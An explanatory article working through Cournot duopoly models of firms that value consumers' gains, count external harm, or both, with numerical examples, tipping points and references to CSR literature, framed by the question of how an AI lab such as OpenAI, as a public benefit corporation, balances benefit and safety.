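# Firms That Value Benefits and Firms That Count Harms: Which Describes an AI Lab?

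## What does it mean for a firm to pursue a social aim?

Textbook economics treats a firm as an organisation that maximizes profit. Many firms say they have a further aim, such as cheap medicines, clean production or wide access to a new technology. Economists usually model these mission-driven firms by adding a term to the objective, which is the quantity managers try to maximize. A *benefit-valuing firm* maximizes profit plus a weight times consumers' gains. A *harm-internalizing firm* maximizes profit minus a weight times the harm its activity does to outsiders, such as people who live downwind of a factory.

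Both firms can truthfully say that they serve the public, but against a rival that cares only about money, the firm that values benefits should sell more than the rival and the firm that counts harms should sell less. Some firms hold both aims at once. Lambertini and Tampieri (2015), in *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly*, modelled a polluting firm that does, and found that its concern for consumers outweighs its concern for the environment when the market is large enough. An AI lab may also claim both aims. The mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The promised benefit is a reason to build more and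 the danger is a reason to hold back, and which prevails depends on their relative sizes and on what competitors do.

### Two firms in one market

A small model makes those sizes visible. In Cournot competition, which the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot introduced in 1838, firms choose quantities at the same time and the market sets the price. Suppose two firms sell an identical good. Firm 1 sells q₁ units, firm 2 sells q₂, and their total is Q. The more they sell together, the lower the price has to be for buyers to take it all:

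price = a − Q

Here a is the price at which the last interested buyer would drop out. Each unit costs c to make. Only the gap between a and c affects the firms' choices, so let a − c = 12. The margin on each unit, price minus cost, is then 12 − Q, and firm 1's profit is

π₁ = (12 − Q) × q₁

How much should firm 1 sell? Suppose its managers expect firm 2 to sell q₂. A little more output earns the margin, 12 − q₁ − q₂, on every added unit. It also lowers the price on the q₁ units that firm 1 was selling anyway, at a cost of q₁ per added unit. Expansion pays until the two are equal, which gives

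q₁ = (12 − q₂) / 2

This is firm 1's best response, the output that best serves its objective given firm 2's output. If firm 2 sells nothing, firm 1 sells 6, as a monopolist would. If firm 2 sells 6, firm 1 sells 3. Firm 2's best response to 3 is 4.5, firm 1's best response to 4.5 is 3.75, and the sequence converges to 4. When each firm sells 4, neither can do better by changing its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Total output is 8, the margin is 4 and each firm earns 16. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, work out the case of n firms on a scale where a − c equals 1. Each profit-maximizer then sells 1/(n + 1). With two firms that is 1/3, which corresponds to 4 when a − c equals 12.

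### What buyers gain and what outsiders lose

Consumer surplus is what buyers would have paid for a good minus what they did pay. To take concrete prices, let c be 3 and a be 15. With 8 units on the market the price is 7. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 15 and so gains almost 8, while the last buyer values the good at just about 7 and gains almost nothing. The gains fall in a straight line from 8 to 0 over 8 units, so together they come to half of 8 × 8, or 32. In general,

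consumer surplus = Q² / 2

External harm is harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. If each unit does harm worth h in money, the total harm is h × Q. When h is 3 and the firms together sell 8 units, outsiders lose 24. That loss appears in neither firm's accounts, and a profit-maximizer would sell 4 units whether h were 3 or 300.

Both quantities can now enter the objective of firm 1:

V₁ = π₁ + α × consumer surplus − β × harm

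The weight α measures how much the firm cares about a dollar of buyers' gains compared with a dollar of its own profit. The weight β does the same for a dollar of harm. The types of firm differ only in these two numbers.

| Firm | α | β | What it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing | 0 | 0 | profit |
| Benefit-valuing | above 0 | 0 | profit + α × consumer surplus |
| Harm-internalizing | 0 | above 0 | profit − β × harm |
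| Counting both | above 0 | above 0 | profit + α × consumer surplus − β × harm |

Villena and Quinteros (2023), in *Corporate Social Responsibility, Environmental Emissions and Time-Consistent Taxation*, use the same objective and the same four types, with each weight between 0 and 1. In their model, firms can also spend money on cleaning up their emissions, which a regulator taxes. One firm with social aims competes against one profit-maximizer. Kopel and Brand (2012), in *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*, use the same pairing, with a social firm that maximizes its profit plus a share of consumer surplus. Economists call this pairing a mixed duopoly, and it is the natural test of a social aim because it shows what the aim changes when the rival still maximizes profit.

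The harm term in Villena and Quinteros's model covers the damage done by the whole market, whereas the one in Lambertini and Tampieri's covers only the firm's own share. This difference does not affect output in the two-firm example, because firm 1 takes firm 2's sales as given, so the harm from those sales is a fixed deduction that firm 1 cannot change. It would matter if firm 1 moved first and its managers foresaw firm 2's reaction, or if each added unit did more damage than the one before.

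The full-welfare firm does not fit in the table. It maximizes everyone's gains, including its rivals' profits, minus all harm:

W = consumer surplus + π₁ + π₂ − harm

Setting α and β to 1 comes close to this but leaves out firm 2's profit, π₂, which can reverse a decision. If each firm sells 4 units and firm 1 then adds a fifth unit, the margin drops from 4 to 3. Buyers gain 8.5, firm 1 loses 1, firm 2 loses 4, and outsiders suffer h more in harm. A firm with both weights at 1 counts a net gain of 7.5 − h, while a full-welfare firm counts only 3.5 − h. If h is 5, only the first would sell the extra unit. The difference of 4 is the price cut on firm 2's four units. That money moves from firm 2 to its customers without making them richer as a group, but a firm that counts buyers and ignores its rival treats it as a gain.

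Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues (2025) also distinguish the harm-internalizing firm from the full-welfare firm in *Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility*. In their duopoly, the full-welfare firm sets its price to cover its cost of making one more unit plus the part of the environmental cost that its customers disregard, as if it had imposed a pollution tax on itself.

### Why a firm would hold such an aim

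The plainest reason is that its owners want it to. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, start from the observation that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom buy electric cars or free-range chicken at a higher price because they care about the effects. Such people may want the same from a company they own. In Hart and Zingales's model an owner prefers a clean technology to a dirty one if

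clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the owner gives to damage. It does the work of β. Suppose the clean option earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution. Society is better off with the clean option, by 100 to 90, yet an owner votes for it only if λ is above 5/6. The argument has a limit that Hart and Zingales concede to Milton Friedman, the economist who held that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals. Where owners could do the same good just as cheaply with their dividends, as with gifts to charity, the company may as well maximize profit. The case for a corporate conscience rests on harms that owners cannot undo afterwards.

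A founder with a social aim must also make it outlast the founder's own control. Hart and Zingales describe an "amoral drift" that works against this. A bidder who cares only about money can offer shareholders slightly more than the clean company is worth, then switch it to the dirty technology and keep the difference. Each small shareholder sells, because one person's refusal would almost certainly not stop the deal. Nobody makes the opposite trade, since it would mean paying $150 for a company that is worth $100 once it is clean. American takeover law has since made such raids harder, though Hart and Zingales think the drift may persist where boards wrongly believe that they must maximize shareholder value. Founders can protect their aim with shares that carry extra votes, a charitable foundation that owns a large block (as at the brewer Carlsberg), shareholder votes on policy, or a mission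 written into the corporate charter. Hart and Zingales were sceptical of charter missions, because courts rarely second-guess boards even when the goal is as simple as profit.

The public benefit corporation gives the written mission legal form. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has offered it since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. This definition covers both a benefit-valuing firm, which produces positive effects, and a harm-internalizing firm, which reduces negative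 ones.

The statute sets no figure for α or β. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* notes that the board decides how to weigh the interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only stockholders can sue over how the board balances the interests. To do so, they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less).

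*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the court's first ruling on these duties, issued on July 29, 2026. A private company had raised money on terms that would lift its investors' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other stockholders sued. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests even when selling control, and it dismissed the claims. It relied on a statutory protection for decisions that are informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve them. That standard allows a very wide range of weights, including α and β close to zero.

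OpenAI's for-profit arm has this legal form. Under an unusual condition of its 2025 restructuring, its directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. In the notation above, profit drops out of the objective for those decisions. The rule does not settle the relative size of α and β, because the mission includes both benefit and safety. The rule's scope is also unclear. In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly described what it counts as a safety or security issue.

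### Sincere aims and profitable ones

A firm can also act responsibly because doing so is profitable. Benabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, distinguish three meanings of corporate responsibility: a longer view of the firm's own interests, good works on behalf of stakeholders who want them, and philanthropy that insiders initiate. The first requires no social aim. In a case that Borsenberger and colleagues describe, customers dislike pollution and pay less for dirty goods, so even a pure profit-maximizer, whose β is zero, cleans up to some degree. It would stop if customers stopped noticing, whereas a harm-internalizing firm would continue at least in part.

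Owners who care only about profit can still have a reason to put weight on consumer surplus. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model, such owners first commit their firms publicly to a value of α, by signing a charter or hiring a manager known to care about consumers, and the firms then compete. A higher α commits a firm to selling more, which induces its rival to sell less. Since both owners reason this way, both choose a positive weight and both earn less. In the two-firm example, their formula gives an α of about 0.22, and each firm's profit falls from 16 to about 12.3. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give the example of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 set up a unit for the least developed countries and rewarded the unit's staff for sales volume instead of profit. Prices in those countries fell, the company hoped for a larger market share, and competitors copied the scheme. In Albuquerque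 and Cabral's *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (2022), by contrast, shareholders gain when firms commit to a mission beyond their own market value.

The same reasoning does not lead a profit-seeking firm to choose a positive β. A firm that commits to counting harm sells less while its rival sells more, and in the two-firm example the firm's profit falls. A commercial motive for restraint must come from elsewhere, such as customers, regulators or the threat of lawsuits.

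A manager whose contract fixes the weight α at 0.22 chooses the same quantity whether or not the owners set it out of concern for customers. Their motive becomes visible when circumstances change and they can choose the weight again. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model, a monopolist that faces no threat of entry sets α to zero because it has no rival whose output a positive weight would reduce, whereas owners who cared about their customers would keep α positive.

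## Why does valuing benefits raise output while counting harm lowers it?

In the two-firm market, a profit-maximizer stops at 4 units, where the margin on another unit no longer outweighs the lower price on the rest. A firm with a social aim also considers how another unit affects buyers or outsiders, so it produces more if it values the benefit to buyers and less if it counts the harm to outsiders.

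### A weight on consumers' gains

Consumer surplus is Q²/2, so a little more output raises it at a rate of Q per added unit. Buyers gain because the price falls on everything they buy, including what they buy from firm 2. A benefit-valuing firm credits itself with a share α of that saving, and its gain from an added unit becomes

12 − 2q₁ − q₂ + α(q₁ + q₂)

Output is at its best level when this equals zero, which gives the best response

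q₁ = (12 − (1 − α)q₂) / (2 − α)

With α at 0 this is the profit-maximizer's rule. With α at 0.5 it becomes 8 − q₂/3. Alone in the market, firm 1 would now sell 8 units instead of 6. It also reduces its output by only a third of a unit for each unit firm 2 adds, while a profit-maximizer reduces its output by half a unit. Gioffré, Tampieri and Villanacci (2021), in *Private versus public companies with strategic CSR*, derive the same two changes for any number of firms. Firm 1 reduces its output less because it cares about all buyers, including firm 2's. The more firm 2 sells, the more units a price cut reaches, and the more firm 1 values that cut.

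Firm 2 still maximizes profit, so it sells (12 − q₁)/2. Both rules hold when firm 1 sells 7.2 and firm 2 sells 2.4, for a total of 9.6.

The extra term αQ acts like a subsidy on each unit. At this outcome it equals 0.5 × 9.6, or 4.8, and a pure profit-maximizer that received a subsidy of 4.8 per unit would also sell 7.2 units. But firm 1 doesn't receive this money, so its profit is only the market margin of 2.4 on 7.2 units, or 17.28.

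That is more than the 16 it earned when it cared only about profit. Firm 1 gains because firm 2 expects it to produce a lot and cuts its own output, which lowers firm 2's profit from 16 to 5.76. Had firm 2 stayed at 4 units, firm 1 would have sold 6.67 and earned only 8.89. Against a rival that only maximizes profit, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm put the most profitable weight at α = 1/3. In the two-firm example, firm 1 then sells 6 units and earns 18, while firm 2 sells 3 and earns 9. The advantage disappears once α exceeds 0.6. At α = 1, firm 1 sells 12 units, the margin is zero and firm 2 sells nothing.

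When every owner chooses a weight, they all lose instead of gaining. Under Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's formula, the weight they choose is 0.22 with two firms, 0.20 with three and 0.09 with ten, and it approaches zero as more firms are added.

How far do these results depend on the straight-line demand curve? For two identical firms, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that a higher weight raises the firm's own output and lowers its rival's whenever

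(1 − α)p′ + (1 − 2α)Qp″ < 0

Here p′ is the slope of the demand curve, which is negative, and p″ measures how the slope changes as output grows. If the demand curve is a straight line, p″ is zero, so the condition holds for every α below 1. The condition can fail if the curve is steep at low output and flattens quickly.

The form of competition matters more. If firms selling an identical good set prices instead of quantities, a weight on consumer surplus still pushes prices down, but it no longer makes the rival cut output. Profits fall, so owners who want only profit set the weight to zero. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm also look at firms whose goods differ. When the goods are partial substitutes, owners choose a larger weight the closer the substitutes are. When the goods are complements, such as printers and ink, each firm's expansion helps the other, and the weights raise both firms' profits.

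Valuing consumers can even leave them with less to buy if it drives firms out of the market. Suppose each firm must pay a fixed cost of 5.5 to stay in business. Four profit-maximizers can survive, since each earns 5.76 before that cost, and together they sell 9.6 units. If owners instead choose how much weight their firms put on consumer surplus, competition becomes so intense that only two firms can cover the cost, and together they sell 9.37 units. Buyers are slightly worse off, even though both remaining firms value consumer surplus. This is the two-firm version of an example Planer-Friedrich and Sahm use to show that such weights can harm competition in the long run.

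### A weight on harm

Each unit does harm h to outsiders, however much either firm sells. A harm-internalizing firm subtracts a share β of it, so its gain from an added unit is

12 − 2q₁ − q₂ − βh

and its best response is

q₁ = (12 − βh − q₂) / 2

Suppose each unit does $4 of harm and firm 1 counts half of it, so βh is $2. Alone in the market, firm 1 would sell 5 units instead of 6. It still cuts its output by half a unit for each unit firm 2 adds, because the harm from its next unit does not depend on firm 2's sales. In equilibrium, firm 1 sells 2.67 units and firm 2 sells 4.67, for a market total of 7.33. Each dollar of βh lowers firm 1's output by two-thirds of a unit and raises firm 2's by a third, so firm 2 replaces half of the cut. Firm 1 sells nothing when βh reaches $6.

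The firm behaves as if it paid a tax of βh on every unit. *Green Consumers and the Transition to Sustainable Production* (Kouider Aissa and Tampieri, 2024) compares the effect of internalizing emissions to that of "higher production costs". If β is 1, the implicit tax equals the full harm, which is what the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments charge polluters.

A self-imposed tax differs from a real one in two ways. First, firm 1 keeps the money. It earns a margin of 4.67 on each of 2.67 units, for a profit of 12.44. A government that taxed firm 1 alone at 2 per unit would collect 5.33 of that. Second, firm 2 does not face the charge, so its profit rises from 16 to 21.78. A government would normally tax both firms. Each would then sell 3.33 units, and the market total would be 6.67 instead of 7.33.

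| Firm 1's aim | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Total | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Profit + 0.5 × consumer surplus | 7.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 17.28 | 5.76 |
| Profit − harm counted at 2 per unit | 2.67 | 4.67 | 7.33 | 12.44 | 21.78 |

Valuing benefits and counting harm move output in opposite directions because they correct different market failures. A profit-maximizer with few rivals sells less than buyers would like, because it treats a lower price as a loss even though buyers gain from it. Counting buyers' gains corrects this by raising output. The same firm sells more than is good for outsiders, because it ignores the harm to them, and counting that harm corrects this by lowering output. The implicit subsidy αQ is larger in a larger market, while the implicit tax βh stays the same, and this difference matters for a firm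 that counts both.

### Whose harm the firm counts

If harm is proportional to output, firm 1 sells the same amount whether it counts its own harm or the whole industry's. The choice affects how much it sells when each additional unit does more harm than the last.

Suppose smoke from two factories drifts over the same town, where a little smoke is a nuisance and a lot makes people ill. Let the total harm be Q²/2, so that each added unit does more damage than the last, and let β be 0.5. If firm 1 considers the whole industry's harm, it counts 0.5 × (q₁ + q₂) against an added unit. If it considers only the damage its own smoke would do by itself, q₁²/2, it counts 0.5 × q₁.

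| What firm 1 counts (β = 0.5) | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own harm | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| The industry's harm | 1.71 | 5.14 | 6.86 |

The gap widens when β is 1. A firm that counts its own harm still sells 2.4 units, while one that counts the industry's harm sells nothing and leaves its rival to supply 6. Only the industry measure captures what firm 1's decision does to the town, because the next unit of smoke enters air that firm 2 has already polluted. Under this measure, each unit that firm 2 adds also makes firm 1's own output more harmful, so firm 1 cuts its output more in response than a profit-maximizer would. Villena and Quinteros use this form of harm in their simulations, with pollution treatment added. Their harm term and the consumer-surplus term both depend on the square of total output, but harm is subtracted and consumer surplus is added.

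Borsenberger and colleagues give a numerical example in which the rival's pollution has a large effect. Their two firms sell somewhat different products, such as parcel delivery services, and each sells 9.20 units when neither counts harm. One firm then gives a weight of 0.3 to the industry's environmental cost. If that cost is proportional to emissions, the firm's sales fall to 8.43 and its rival's rise to 9.39. In one case where each additional unit of emissions adds more cost than the last, the firm's sales fall to 4.42 and its rival's rise to 10.39. Part of this larger fall occurs because the next unit of emissions is more costly in the second case, but the rival produces about three-quarters of the emissions that make it so costly.

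The same question arises for benefits, where it matters even in the simplest case. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm compare a firm that values all consumers with one that values only its own customers, whose surplus they measure as q₁²/2. With α at 0.5, the firm that values only its own customers would sell 6 units instead of 7.2, because it ignores how its price cut benefits firm 2's customers. In their model, owners who want only profit prefer to commit their firm to valuing all consumers.

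### Cleaner output instead of less output

So far, the firm has been able to reduce harm only by selling less. Most real firms can also spend money to reduce the harm from each unit they sell, which economists call abatement. For example, a factory can fit a filter or switch to a cleaner fuel.

In Kouider Aissa and Tampieri's model of the filter, a firm's emissions equal its output minus its abatement. Abating z units costs z²/2, so each further unit costs more to remove. Some firms maximize profit alone, while others maximize profit minus a weight times their own emissions. This weight corresponds to βh. In the model, a higher weight lowers the firm's output, raises its abatement and raises the output of its profit-maximizing rivals.

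Kouider Aissa and Tampieri's formulas reproduce the earlier figures if the government does not tax emissions and consumers do not care about them. With two firms, a − c at 12 and a weight of 2 (they keep it below 1), the harm-internalizing firm sells 2.67 units and its rival sells 4.67. The harm-internalizing firm also abates 2 units of emissions, the point at which removing one more would cost as much as the firm thinks it is worth. It therefore emits 0.67, compared with 4 for a profit-maximizer facing another profit-maximizer. Abatement accounts for 2 of the 3.33 reduction, and lower sales account for the other 1.33.

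In this model, abatement does not make the cut in output any smaller. The filter removes a fixed amount of emissions, and each further unit of output still adds a full unit, so the harm the firm counts against the next sale is unchanged. Cleaner fuel does make the cut smaller, because it lowers the harm from each unit. Suppose each unit does harm of 2, the firm counts all of it, and reducing the harm per unit by r adds r²/2 to the cost of making it. The firm then reduces the harm per unit by 1, at a cost of 0.5. It now counts 1.5 against each sale instead of 2, made up of the 0.5 and the remaining harm of 1. It sells 3 units instead of 2.67, and its total harm is 3, compared with 5.33 if it could only sell less.

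If clean production cost almost nothing extra, a firm that counts harm would cut its output only slightly. Abatement cannot turn that cut into an increase, because a cleaner unit still costs more to make or does some harm. Borsenberger and colleagues model firms that can choose their emissions per unit. In their case with proportional cost, the firm that counts harm reduces its emissions per unit by about 3 percent and its output by about 8 percent.

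Customers who care about pollution also make the drop in output smaller. In Kouider Aissa and Tampieri's model, "green" consumers pay extra for goods from a firm that internalizes its emissions. The simulations start with 80 percent of consumers being green and a premium equal to 80 percent of the firm's own weight on emissions. An average premium of 1.28 then offsets most of a self-imposed charge of 2, and the firm's sales in the two-firm example fall only from 4 to 3.52.

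Spending on pollution treatment also helps to tell the two kinds of firm apart. Villena (2020), in *What Corporate Social Responsibility Motivations are better for The Environment?*, puts both weights into one model of a social firm and a profit-maximizing rival. For a given emissions tax, a larger weight on harm lowers the social firm's output and raises its treatment spending. A larger weight on consumer surplus leaves that spending unchanged and, in a large enough market, raises output. So a firm that grows without spending more on treatment is behaving like a benefit-valuing firm, even if it says it cares about harm to outsiders.

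### One name for two kinds of firm

Many papers call both kinds of firm "socially responsible" or CSR (corporate social responsibility) firms. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm define CSR as all social and environmentally friendly activities beyond what the law requires, but the firms in their model count only consumer surplus. According to Villena and Quinteros, most earlier models define a CSR firm this way, while a second group of papers adds environmental damage. Villena and Quinteros apply the label to both kinds, but they separate "consumer-friendly" from "environmentally friendly" firms and point out that the two concerns push production in opposite directions. Kouider Aissa and Tampieri use the clearer term *environmental* CSR.

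Borsenberger and colleagues describe both their harm-internalizing firm and their full-welfare firm as committed to CSR, so a statement such as "CSR firms produce more" can't be assessed without knowing the firm's objective. In the case with proportional cost, a firm that switches from pure profit-maximization to internalizing harm cuts its sales from 9.20 to 8.43. If it switches to maximizing full welfare, which includes buyers' gains, its sales rise to 15.42.

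## Where does the balance tip for a firm that counts both?

A firm that values benefits and also counts harm applies an implicit subsidy of αQ and an implicit tax of βh to the same unit of output. In the two-firm market, firm 1's gain from an added unit becomes

12 − 2q₁ − q₂ + α(q₁ + q₂) − βh

and its best response is

q₁ = (12 − βh − (1 − α)q₂) / (2 − α)

Firm 2 still maximizes profit, so it sells (12 − q₁)/2. Substituting that for q₂ and solving gives firm 1's output in equilibrium:

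q₁ = [12(1 + α) − 2βh] / (3 − α)

This gives 7.2 units when α is 0.5 and there is no harm, and 2.67 units when α is 0 and βh is 2, as before.

The tipping point is the level of harm at which such a firm produces exactly what a profit-maximizer would, which here is 4 units. Setting q₁ to 4 gives βh = 8α. There is also a quicker way to find it. When both firms sell 4 units, a little more output leaves firm 1's profit unchanged, which is why a profit-maximizer stops there. Only the social terms remain to decide the matter, so the firm expands if

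αQ > βh

where Q is the 8 units that two profit-maximizers would sell. With α at 0.5, the tip comes at a βh of 4.

| βh (α = 0.5) | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Total | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 17.28 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 17.92 | 10.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 11.52 | 23.04 |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 |

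Some concern for harm raises firm 1's profit. A weight of 0.5 on consumers makes the firm sell more than the 6 units that would earn it the most, and counting harm reduces its sales towards 6. Its profit peaks at 18, when βh is 1.5.

The firm tips at a harm of h = 8α/β per unit, so the tipping point depends only on the ratio of the weights. It is 8 per unit whether the firm gives both buyers and outsiders half weight or gives both full weight, but a firm with full weights moves further in either direction.

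### Why the size of the market matters

The 12 in these formulas is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of a unit. Call it m. Two profit-maximizers sell 2m/3 between them, so the firm that counts both expands if

m > 3βh / (2α)

When α is 0.5 and βh is 3, a firm that counts both benefits and harms expands in any market where m is above 9, because αQ grows with the market and βh does not.

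This logic underlies the result of Lambertini and Tampieri, whose responsible firm counts consumer surplus and its own share of pollution. In a large enough market, it produces and earns more than its profit-seeking competitors, and social welfare is higher. The result also holds when the government sets the best possible tax on pollution. The condition on market size is essential, but the abstract of an earlier version, Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), *Corporate Social Responsibility in a Mixed Oligopoly*, left it out and stated that the responsible firm earns more.

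In the two-firm example, the firm that sells more also earns more, because both firms receive the same margin on each unit. This is no longer guaranteed once the responsible firm also pays for cleaner technology. Lambertini, Palestini and Tampieri (2016) modelled such a firm over time in *CSR in an asymmetric duopoly with environmental externality*. In their model, firms build up capacity, pollution accumulates and slowly decays, and the responsible firm funds research to reduce it.

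The working paper behind that article, *CSR in an Asymmetric Duopoly with Environmental Externalities* (2014), gives the firm's long-run output, which has the same form as the formula above. The only change is in the charge the firm imposes on itself:

βh = weight on pollution × emissions per unit / (discount rate + decay rate)

Emissions that linger do harm for longer, so the firm gives them more weight. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year and pollution decays at 45 percent a year, it counts a unit of emissions as twice the harm the unit does in its first year. If pollution decays at only 5 percent, it counts the unit as ten times that harm, and the market must be five times as large before the firm expands.

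Lambertini and colleagues find two thresholds. In a small market the responsible firm sells less than its rival and earns less. Above the lower threshold it sells more but still earns less, because the extra sales don't yet pay for the research. Above the higher threshold it is ahead on both. (The paper's introduction has the middle case the other way round, but its formulas support this version.)

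The responsible firm can also earn more than its rival while earning less than it would have by maximizing profit, because its expansion shrinks the rival's profit. In the two-firm example, firm 1 earns more than it would have as a profit-maximizer only if it sells between 4 and 8 units. At 10 units it would earn 10 and firm 2 would earn 1, but firm 1 would have earned 16 as a profit-maximizer.

How much market size matters depends on how harm is assumed to grow. Suppose harm grows with the square of industry output, as k × Q²/2, and the firm counts a share β of it. Each extra unit then adds αQ to the gains the firm counts and βkQ to the harm it counts. Both terms are proportional to Q, so the firm expands whenever α exceeds βk, whatever the size of the market. A large market therefore favours expansion only where harm grows more slowly than consumers' gains, and the harm from some dangerous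 activities plainly grows at least as fast.

### More output and more pollution

A responsible firm on the expanding side of its tipping point can emit more than a rival that seeks only profit. *On the Evolutionary Interplay between Environmental CSR and Emission Tax* (Iannucci and Tampieri, 2022) extends the two-term formula to any number of firms and allows each firm to pay for abatement. For example, one responsible firm might compete with three profit-seekers in a market where m is 0.7 and emissions are untaxed. The responsible firm puts a weight of 0.43 on consumer surplus and charges itself 0.15 per unit of emissions. That charge is below its tipping point of 0.24, so the firm expands. By the paper's formula, with the abatement cost used in its simulations, the responsible firm sells 0.22 units, abates 0.04 and emits 0.18, while each profit-seeker sells and emits 0.12.

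In the full model, firms keep switching to whichever objective earns more. The responsible firms emit more than the profit-seekers at every tax rate simulated. Even so, environmental damage is lowest when a tax is in place and about a fifth of firms are responsible, because the tax gives the profit-seekers a reason to abate too.

Emissions and output therefore have separate tipping points. Suppose a firm in the two-firm market has α at 0.5 and buys the filter from the earlier example. The filter removes βh units of emissions, leaving 7.2 − 1.8βh. The firm's emissions match a profit-maximizer's 4 when βh is about 1.8, but its output does not fall to 4 until βh is 4. Between those two values, the firm sells more than a profit-maximizer but pollutes less. Below 1.8, it sells more and pollutes more.

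### The full-welfare firm tips earlier

A full-welfare firm has a simpler rule. When it adds a unit, the price falls slightly on all the units already on the market. Buyers gain exactly what the two sellers lose, so the price cut drops out of the calculation. What remains is the value of the new unit to its buyer, minus the cost of making it and the harm it does:

12 − Q − h

Since 12 − Q is the margin between price and cost, the firm expands as long as harm per unit is below the margin. When two profit-maximizers share the market the margin is 4, so a full-welfare firm in place of one of them expands if h is below 4 and contracts if h is above 4. Combined with firm 2's best response, the rule gives

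q₁ = 12 − 2h and q₂ = h

Firm 1 withdraws from the market when h reaches 6. At that point firm 2 is a monopolist selling 6 units at a margin of 6, and even the first unit from firm 1 would do as much harm as good.

For a firm with both α and β at 1, the balance does not tip until h reaches 8, because the firm ignores the profit firm 2 loses when the price falls. It therefore still expands at levels of harm where society would be better off with less output.

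| Harm per unit | Sales, α = β = 1 | Sales, full welfare | Welfare if firm 1 seeks profit | Welfare if α = β = 1 | Welfare if firm 1 seeks full welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At a harm of 6, the firm that gives full weight to its customers and to the victims of its pollution leaves society worse off than a profit-maximizer would. It sells 6 units, while the profit-maximizer would sell 4 and the full-welfare firm would sell none. This also qualifies the finding that a large market makes such a firm good for welfare. With equal weights on buyers and outsiders, the firm expands once m exceeds 1.5h, but expansion helps society only once m exceeds 3h.

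A firm could correct for this without counting its rival's profit by weighting harm twice as heavily as consumers' gains. It would then tip at h = 4, as the full-welfare firm does. The right ratio depends on the number of competitors, because with more of them output is already closer to what buyers want and an extra unit does less good. With ten firms in the market, the margin falls to about 1.1 and the full-welfare firm tips there, whereas a firm with α and β at 1 tips at 10.9.

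### When counting harm makes things worse

In *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969), the economist James Buchanan observed that when the polluter is a monopolist, Pigou's tax on the full harm can make society worse off. A monopolist already holds output down to keep its price up, and the tax pushes output down further.

In the example, a monopolist facing m = 12 sells 6 units. If each unit does harm of 4, the best output for society is 8. A tax of 4 per unit cuts output to 4 and lowers welfare from 30 to 24. The government would have to subsidize this polluter by 4 per unit to raise output to 8. A tax can raise welfare only when harm per unit exceeds 6, and a tax equal to the full harm does so only when harm per unit exceeds 8.

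A firm that counts harm behaves as if it paid the tax, so the same argument applies to it. Suppose h is 3 in the two-firm market and firm 1 counts all of it. Firm 1 sells 2 units, firm 2 sells 5, and welfare is 38.5. If firm 1 cared only about profit, welfare would be 40. Counting the harm spares outsiders some of it, but buyers lose more than outsiders gain. When only one firm counts harm in full, doing so raises welfare only if h exceeds 4.8.

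This argument applies only where harm is modest compared with the margin and the firm has real power over the price. It does not justify ignoring pollution. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys the theory since the 1960s for markets ranging from monopoly to price competition between firms whose goods differ.

### A numerical case with cleaner technology

The duopoly of Borsenberger and colleagues shows both the tipping rule and Buchanan's effect in a richer setting, where each firm chooses how much to sell and how dirty each unit is. A unit costs 1 to make by the dirtiest method, which produces 5 units of emissions. Reducing emissions per unit to e adds (5 − e)² to the cost. Buyers will pay 0.2 less for a product for each unit of emissions, but each unit of emissions does 1 of harm.

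Firm 1 always seeks profit. Firm 2 takes one of three aims, and the harm-only version gives the industry's harm a weight of 0.3.

| Firm 2's aim | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Firm 2's emissions per unit | Total emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 9.20 | 9.20 | 4.90 | 90.2 | 224 |
| Profit − 0.3 × harm | 9.39 | 8.43 | 4.75 | 86.1 | 222 |
| Full welfare | 7.64 | 15.42 | 4.50 | 106.9 | 236 |

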